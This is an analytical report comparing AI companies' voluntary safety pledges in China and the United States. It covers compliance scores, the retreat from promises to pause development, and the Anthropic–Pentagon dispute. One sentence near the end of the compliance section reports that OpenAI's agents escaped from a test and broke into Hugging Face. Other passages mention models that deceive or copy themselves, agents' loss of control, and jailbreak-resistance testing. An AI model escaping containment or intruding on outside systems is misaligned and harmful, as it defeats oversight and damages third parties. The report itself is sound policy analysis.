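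In the rewritten sixth commitment, signatories promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. This is firmer on misuse than the 2024 text. But the revision drops the earlier reference to "uncontrollable elements", so it has less on models that escape control, and it still includes no promise to stop.

The framework is in Chinese and English, and is evidently meant for a foreign audience as well as a domestic one. The Chinese version describes the companies' self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society, while the English version describes it as a foundation for the trust of "the international community".

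Researchers have disagreed about who was supposed to sign the framework. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest treated it as a second round of commitments and saw a warning sign in the fact that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent". A published reply called the article highly misleading. According to the reply, the framework was only the alliance's plan for further work, so naturally companies hadn't signed it yet, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the original commitments.

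The framework supports the reply on the main point. It is described in its own text as an initiative of the association's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and unlike the 2024 text, it has no list of companies. However, "work plan" is an odd description of seven promises written in the same form as the first six. The academy also announced that it would put the framework into practice with "signatory companies", through disclosure and testing, but did not say whether it meant the original 17. DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of its intentions either way, though it would be stronger evidence if the alliance invited companies to sign and DeepSeek refused.

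### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association was new when it put its name on the framework. Its founders had announced it in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, and described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name calls it a research network, which is more accurate than "association". Its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT.

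Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that the institute mainly represents China in international discussions. It also advises the government. Unlike Britain's institute, which tests models, it shows few signs of taking on testing, although some of its members run their own tests. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, and no Chinese-language website. An official from China's main economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear.

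When the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024, some observers wondered whether this meant a body that would test frontier models, so they had expected more than the association. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association largely because it wanted a part in global discussions, and that a network suited officials because they didn't have to choose among rival institutions.

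The association's founding document, written for a foreign audience, calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. This is close to what the Seoul signatories promised. In this respect, the document goes further than the pledges Chinese companies signed at home, which contain baselines but attach nothing to them.

The association can't investigate a company that breaks its pledge. It may still help indirectly, since its leaders include people the government listens to, such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. One member, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, has produced something closer to a full safety framework. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing frontier risks and an analysis of the risks posed by Chinese and foreign models. But this framework doesn't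 commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

### Pledges about agents

In 2026 Chinese pledges began to focus on agents. Thirteen companies signed agent safety commitments through the alliance in early February. An agent called OpenClaw then spread rapidly in China, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings about it. The alliance began collecting good practices from the cloud companies that host such agents, and testing their security.

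On 13 July another body, the Internet Society of China, released a pact on how AI agents handle personal information. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) calls it the China Internet Association. The first 31 companies to sign included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine. CAICT was involved here too, and its chief engineer said at the launch that companies must control risks at every stage of collecting, storing and processing data, according to 凤凰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026).

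The largest of these agreements in scope is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which 20 founding organisations released on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures:

1. build systems for trusting agents
2. build infrastructure that connects them
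3. make agents from different companies work together
4. strengthen their security
5. improve how companies govern them
6. protect users
7. spread agents through industry
8. make the technology widely available

Half of the list is about making agents more useful and more common. The fourth measure has the most to do with safety. According to *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026), it calls for risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and "circuit breakers" that activate when something goes wrong, and it lists loss of control among the dangers. Companies promise only to try to ensure that models and plug-ins come from reliable sources.

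The government had already assigned this work to industry. 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) reports that the convention carries out a task set in a state policy document on AI agents, to "strengthen industry self-discipline". The China Federation of Internet Societies, which the national internet regulator supervises, organised the drafting. In the theory of voluntary agreements, by contrast, companies regulate themselves to keep the state out.

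The founders promised to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. But DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) points out that the convention has no binding force. The public would also have trouble noticing that an agent lacked a circuit breaker until it needed one. The founders are a different group from the companies that signed in 2024. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the 20, including phone makers and security companies, and none of the 18 is a model start-up such as DeepSeek or Zhipu.

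A narrower pact on payments is more substantial. In August the Payment & Clearing Association of China published rules, drawn up under the central bank's guidance, for agents that make payments. 吴 (2026) reports in *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* that before members let an agent start payments on its own, they should report to the association, test the service, and have human support and a way to reverse the change. Members also have to limit transactions and handle complaints. Reporting before launch gives the association time to object, and customers who lose money will usually notice and complain. The frontier safety commitments contain no similar duty to report before a release.

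In less than two years, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu each signed the 2024 commitments, the July pact and the Wuzhen convention. The bodies that convened them answer to different parts of the state: the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the central bank. Some of the overlap may exist because each agency wants a say over AI agents, which would fit Zhang's account of Chinese regulators protecting their own interests.

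### What the binding rules cover

China's strictest AI rules concern the content that models produce for the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can make a company suspend a service that breaks the rules. These rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

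A technical standard published in 2024 spells out the tests. It lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it is asked from a second bank of acceptable ones, so that a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. The standard also told companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these.

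A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since taken over this role. The "T" means it is formally only recommended, but a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is compulsory. In 2025 the responsible committee collected examples of how companies were applying both standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretariat of the National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes inquiry* (2025). Officials also enforce the labelling rules. In February 2026 the internet regulator cracked down on people spreading unlabelled false information made with AI, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

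Children are the other clear priority. In April 2026 the regulator and four other agencies issued rules for chatbots that act as emotional companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares them with the December 2025 draft. The agencies relaxed several provisions that companies would have found hard to follow. For instance, they dropped the requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user talks about suicide, although the company must still intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But they tightened the rules on children. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14.

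The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. TechNode reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen would shut down AI agent features on that day. The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the rules, though they may also have had commercial reasons. No comparable product change has followed the safety pledges.

The rules on ethics review, also from April 2026, are closer to what the pledges cover. The industry ministry and nine other institutions now require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The effect of the rules will depend on the supporting standards, which CAICT plans to help write. CAICT has also said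 it may set up a review centre. It would then draft companies' pledges, test their models and review their projects, while depending on those companies' cooperation for much of its work.

China's binding requirements on catastrophic AI risk are limited. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Companies that signed the December 2024 commitments therefore promised more on this point than the law requires, which is an argument for having the commitments.

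Chinese officials are paying more attention to these risks. In February 2025 the government added AI to the dangers officials should monitor under its national emergency plan. The main committee for AI security standards set up an AI safety working group in March 2026, chaired by the director of Shanghai AI Lab. That September the committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and the internet regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks, according to headlines from Concordia AI. Such standards can become tests required for registration, as happened with political content.

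A general AI law is much less certain. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed one, and one group's latest outline would require developers to monitor for and prevent catastrophic loss of control. But two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the technology is changing too fast for a unified law now. Companies have little reason to think neglecting their pledges will bring such a law sooner.

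### Enforceable at will, or a sign of loyalty?

One plausible reading of a pledge that a company makes through a ministry's own institute is that officials can enforce it whenever they like. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. A company that signed at the ministry's invitation would find it hard to tell the ministry that the promise was only voluntary. Two of the signatories are parts of state-owned groups, whose senior managers owe their jobs to the state. Officials can also summon the whole industry within days of deciding that something matters, as they did with the internet platforms in 2021.

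The alliance's pledges have also come before regulation in the past. In May 2019 it published a draft pledge on self-discipline, which New America's *Translation* (2019) describes as relatively general. Singer says that this pledge and related recommendations by the alliance's working groups formed the basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The pledge may not have influenced those rules, though, since officials may already have been planning them. If the pattern holds, law will follow the 2024 commitments, and companies would benefit from complying early.

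On the second reading, companies sign to show loyalty, and officials may let the promise lapse when growth matters more. Signing commits a company to little, because the text contains no promise to stop, no dates and no penalty, while refusing an invitation from the ministry's institute could hurt it. Elmgren, Singer and Guest conclude that frontier safety comes second to development and economic growth in Chinese policy. The agenda of the alliance's February 2026 meeting supports their conclusion. A ministry official set out four priorities, and stronger self-regulation was part of the last one, after chips and industrial models, wider use of AI, and international cooperation.

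The companies never promised to hold back a model that is too dangerous to release, which considerably weakens the first reading. If officials wanted to stop such a release, they would have to use their own powers, and they could do that to a company that had signed nothing. The pledges do make it easier for officials to ask about safety teams and test results, and a company with a named safety leader at least has someone to answer them.

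There seems to be no public case of officials penalising a company for breaking one of these commitments. Officials may be guiding companies privately, which would leave few traces, and companies that are inclined to comply are unlikely to complain. But for political content, officials set a pass mark, test for it before launch and publicise crackdowns, and secrecy alone is hard to accept as the explanation for that difference. They could do the same for AI help with biological weapons, and CAICT now has at least the outline of a suitable test.

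In the earlier invented example, a company expected to lose 50 by breaking a pledge that cost 40 to keep. If officials punish only one in five of the breaches they notice, the expected loss falls to 10. For now, a Chinese company that refuses to delay a model for a safety test probably faces an expected loss closer to 10, while one that skips its political content tests faces a loss closer to 50. The academy could narrow that gap without a new law by naming the models that fail its tests.

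## What compliance scores show about AI companies

Researchers have begun to grade AI companies on their safety promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves. In the two largest efforts, one on the White House commitments of 2023 and the other on the wider safety practices of nine leading developers, researchers found big differences between companies. The way they produced the scores makes it risky to treat these as differences between countries.

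### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording the companies had signed. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

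Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as the one about protecting children, which doesn't specify what a company has to do.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testers had covered every danger named in the commitments, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

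The companies scored highest on watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. But companies that made no audio or image models got these points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because of Palantir, which gets zero in their text and full marks in their table. According to the text, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

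A company may score zero here and still guard its weights well, because a sensible security team might not want to describe its defences. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For the other seven, a missing point means only that the company hasn't shown it kept the promise. Still, for each security indicator, at least one company's public documents were enough to meet it, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

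The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Did the Frontier Model Forum change its members?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum might be part of the reason, since it publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies carry out their commitments.

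About three percentage points of the 34-point gap come from the scoring itself. One indicator is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information about risks, and belonging to the forum was enough to meet it. All six members met it, as did one of the ten other companies.

Selection probably explains much more. All six forum members were among the seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023, and they were already the most involved in talks about frontier safety. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but the July group and the forum overlap too closely for the study to separate the effect of signing early from that of forum membership. Inflection, the only July signatory that never joined the forum, scored 37%, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

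The commitments also suit forum members better than the other signatories. A promise to protect the weights of frontier models is barely relevant to a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Wang and colleagues think it was a mistake to ask all signatories for the same commitments.

Apple is richer than most of the companies that scored higher, so money alone doesn't explain the scores. But Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents, and it wasn't competing to build the most capable models.

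Scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined the forum in May 2024 would help show whether membership changed anything. Without those scores, the more likely explanation is that companies with more to report joined the forum. Similarly, companies that joined America's Climate Challenge programme early had already invested more in controlling pollution.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a broader set of practices. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. They also surveyed all nine companies, and five replied. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

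Reviewers graded only the areas they knew well and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

| Company | Owner's base | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
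| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D- |

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and some of its indicators reflect that. They include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could decline to do either without breaking any pledge.

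Meta's results show how much scores depend on the method. It scored 67% on the White House commitments, well above average, but got a D+ overall from the institute's panel. On current harms, one reviewer called Meta notorious for children's safety problems and cited a $375 million jury finding. The study of the White House commitments gave Meta credit on the same subject for its partnerships.

### Countries or companies?

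The five American-owned companies average about 1.78 on the index, the three Chinese companies 0.74, and the one European company 0.33. The difference between the American and Chinese companies is probably not due to chance alone. Of the 56 possible groups of three scores from those eight companies, only three average 0.74 or less.

The economic system didn't necessarily cause the 1.04-point gap between the American and Chinese averages. Anthropic and xAI operate under the same federal laws and courts, but their scores are 2.01 points apart, about twice that gap. Without the top three companies, the American average drops to just under 1. Rankings also changed in the roughly half a year since the previous edition, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh, while the American economic system stayed much the same.

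Nine companies are too few to isolate the effect of a system, because they differ in so many other ways. The leading American companies are richer than DeepSeek or Mistral and have far more computing power. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, several people argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese developers with less of it for testing. Chinese companies want those limits lifted, so they have a reason to make this argument, but it is plausible. The Asia Society also found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the law, which is easier to attribute to a state-led economy.

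The panel's grades for Z.ai and Alibaba include some credit for Chinese regulation. The Future of Life Institute says the grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment because neither company had published its own safety framework. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American and European practices.

Neither the index nor the White House study covers a company from a clearly coordinated market economy. The index includes no German, Japanese or South Korean companies, and Hall and Soskice treated France, Mistral's home country, as an ambiguous case. All 16 companies in the White House study come from liberal market economies (14 from the United States, Cohere from Canada and Stability AI from Britain). Their scores still ranged from 13% to 83%, and the type of economy can't explain this variation.

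The national gap also depends on what the panel was grading. Converting the letter grades to numbers on the index's own scale gives these approximate averages:

| Area | American companies | Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The gap almost disappears for current harms, the area that relies most on how models have behaved in safety tests and in the real world. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta and xAI in this area. The Chinese companies fall furthest behind in risk assessment, where reviewers found little or nothing from them to grade.

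### Promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a model requires a larger sacrifice than any other safety pledge, so it is the best test of whether a company will keep a pledge against its own interests. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

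Anthropic's change is the easiest to check. Its original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's AI outgrows the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

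The difference is clearest for AI that could do the work of a top research team. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even groups backed by powerful states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, central records of all critical development work, and published risk reports that outsiders review. The company could carry out all of these substantial measures and still go ahead with a model it couldn't show to be safe.

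Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
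- Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- The strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

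This is the free-rider problem again, and Anthropic's reasoning about it is sound as far as it goes. But the company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". By May 2025 it had put in place its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, with a burden it considered reasonable. It therefore rewrote the pledge before keeping it became difficult, so outsiders have no evidence that it would ever have paused.

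Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. To its credit, it considered and rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. The new version is more honest than a loose definition would have been.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. One participant in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments and that some now consider such promises worthless.

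Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, as the Seoul text requires, but the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to halt development in extreme cases. California's law also lets companies make such changes if they explain them.

Anthropic has retained a conditional promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Whether rival companies could meet such a condition depends partly on their governments.

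The evidence about the other three companies is thinner. The Future of Life Institute relies on one reviewer's judgement that OpenAI left room to relax its requirements depending on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind "effectively voided" earlier pause commitments, and that Meta also retreated. OpenAI introduced the clause allowing this in April 2025 and promised to announce any adjustment. The institute also found that between 2024 and 2026 all four companies reversed their bans on military uses of their AI.

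Anthropic kept its lead despite this. The panel gave its safety framework a B-, the best grade of the nine, because it was the most detailed. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but a company with a long, carefully written framework can still outscore its competitors after removing the framework's most demanding promise.

### How many companies kept the Seoul promise to publish?

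Seven of the nine companies in the index, all except Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed the Seoul commitments. The signatories' safety frameworks were due before the French summit of February 2025. By June 2026, Z.ai and Mistral still had not published one. Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have an unpublished framework.

Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, G42 and Naver have also published frameworks, so at least ten of the sixteen original signatories have kept this promise in some form. Some did so late or only partly. xAI published a draft at the time of the summit and said a final version would follow within three months, but it took about six.

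Most of the best-known signatories therefore published something, but they did less well at including what a framework is supposed to contain. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. The reviewers also noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

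### Chinese models released without test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of these models, or 3.6%. Only nine, about 1%, had such a result at or before launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises Reuters' report of these findings.

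SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models. The other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

The companies may have run the tests privately, so these numbers don't show that they skipped them. The numbers also don't show that the companies broke the commitments they signed in December 2024, because those commitments don't require them to publish test results and the count begins more than three years before anyone signed.

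The number of releases also matters, because counting them gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese developers turned early to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and companies often release these in many sizes. A fairer measure would cover only each company's most capable models since December 2024 and apply the same test to American companies. American developers would probably still score higher, but perhaps by much less.

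Most results from CAICT's safety benchmark, which ChinAI traces back to April 2024, are anonymous, so they can't be included in a count like this one. Chinese authorities began building another benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it deals with concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. It may therefore add little about catastrophic risks, even if the results are public.

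Z.ai, one of the nine companies, has changed course since the panel graded it. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reported in August that the company had invested heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release delays some customers' access, so it is better evidence of serious intent than signing another pledge would be.

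### Measuring what companies publish

All these scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. Suppose one company keeps 20 of 30 promises and publishes evidence of all 20, while another keeps 27 but publishes evidence of only 15. The first scores 67% and the second 50%. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

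The law affects how much companies disclose. California and the EU require developers to write safety frameworks, and the institute noticed that five companies published or expanded theirs as legal deadlines approached. A higher score may therefore reflect a new law more than an earlier pledge. Chinese companies give the results of their content tests to regulators when they register a service, but this does not raise their scores in a study of public documents.

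A company's language and size can also affect its score. Wang and colleagues supplemented their own reading with an automated search in English, which suited their mostly American sample but would miss a good deal in China or Japan. A large company can employ people to write a detailed report for every model and answer a 35-question survey, while a start-up may have the same engineers testing a model and preparing it for release.

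Open release makes the comparison even harder. A company that gives away a model's weights has no reason to report measures for keeping them secret. It also loses control over the model's safeguards, because people who download the model can remove them with further training. But outsiders can test an open model without waiting for the developer's report.

Such tests give a rather different picture from the disclosure scores. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, measured how often models resisted attempts to trick them into producing harmful content. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and the Chinese company MiniMax's M2 both resisted every attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 resisted 97%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42%. Two of Alibaba's models scored 84% and 32%, so a single grade for a company can hide a large difference between its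 products.

These models are now old, and one vendor's test covers only a few kinds of danger. But researchers at Shanghai AI Lab also found broadly similar problems across about 20 Chinese and Western models, according to the newsletter Import AI. Testing a finished model still can't show whether its developer ran the checks it promised before release, or how the company uses more powerful models it hasn't released. OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in the safety index, whose panel ranked it first for risk assessment. Weeks after the panel received its evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

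## Case reports: AI pledges under rivalry between states

Compliance scores can't show whether a company would keep a pledge that its own government wanted it to drop. In early 2026, the United States government pressed one company to drop a pledge, and the lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed public record. Rivalry with China has tested other pledges less directly, when companies sell to militaries or offer to slow down on conditions that depend on what competitors do.

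### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking forbidden uses. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

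In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

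On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, noted that the two threats were inconsistent, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

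Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, which had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts hadn't yet ended, though by then she had temporarily blocked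 some of the measures. They also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI company will keep a safety limit when doing so hurts its own interests. But it covers only two narrow limits, and the company had already relaxed its other restrictions on military work. In the same week, it also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

### Two courts, two answers

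Hegseth had used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and challenges to each went to a different court. Lin reviewed his use of one statute and the orders that he and Trump had announced on social media. She suspended these measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

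The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which handled the other statute, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. At a hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach", but her two colleagues doubted that judges could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September those two outvoted her, holding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

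For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain, but civilian agencies cannot use Trump's order as grounds to cut Anthropic off. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court hadn't decided whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

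Even Lin's ruling protects safety pledges only in part. It covers what Anthropic said about its limits, but Lin repeated several times that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked. A company that quietly refused the same demand would have a weaker free-speech claim. Companies therefore have a legal reason to announce their limits and defend them publicly, which also makes the limits easier for outsiders to check.

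Much like administrative guidance, Hegseth's announcement also had effects well beyond its legal force. The Justice Department later told Lin that the designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then contractors were already looking for ways to stop depending on Anthropic, because cautious suppliers act before a court rules on which parts of a minister's threat are lawful.

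### Who backed the company, and who replaced it

American technology associations sided with Anthropic, but they lacked the power over government that Hall and Soskice attribute to strong business groups. TechNet (2026) and three other associations filed a brief about the harm to the rest of the industry, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in a personal capacity. Such briefs can help persuade a judge, but none of the four associations could get its members to refuse to take Anthropic's place.

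OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the contract included similar limits, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". Either way, the Pentagon had another supplier by the end of the day. Anthropic's pledge had been worth making because it might keep frontier AI out of certain uses. Anthropic kept the pledge, but one company's refusal couldn't have that effect when the government could buy from a competitor, which is another instance of the free-rider problem.

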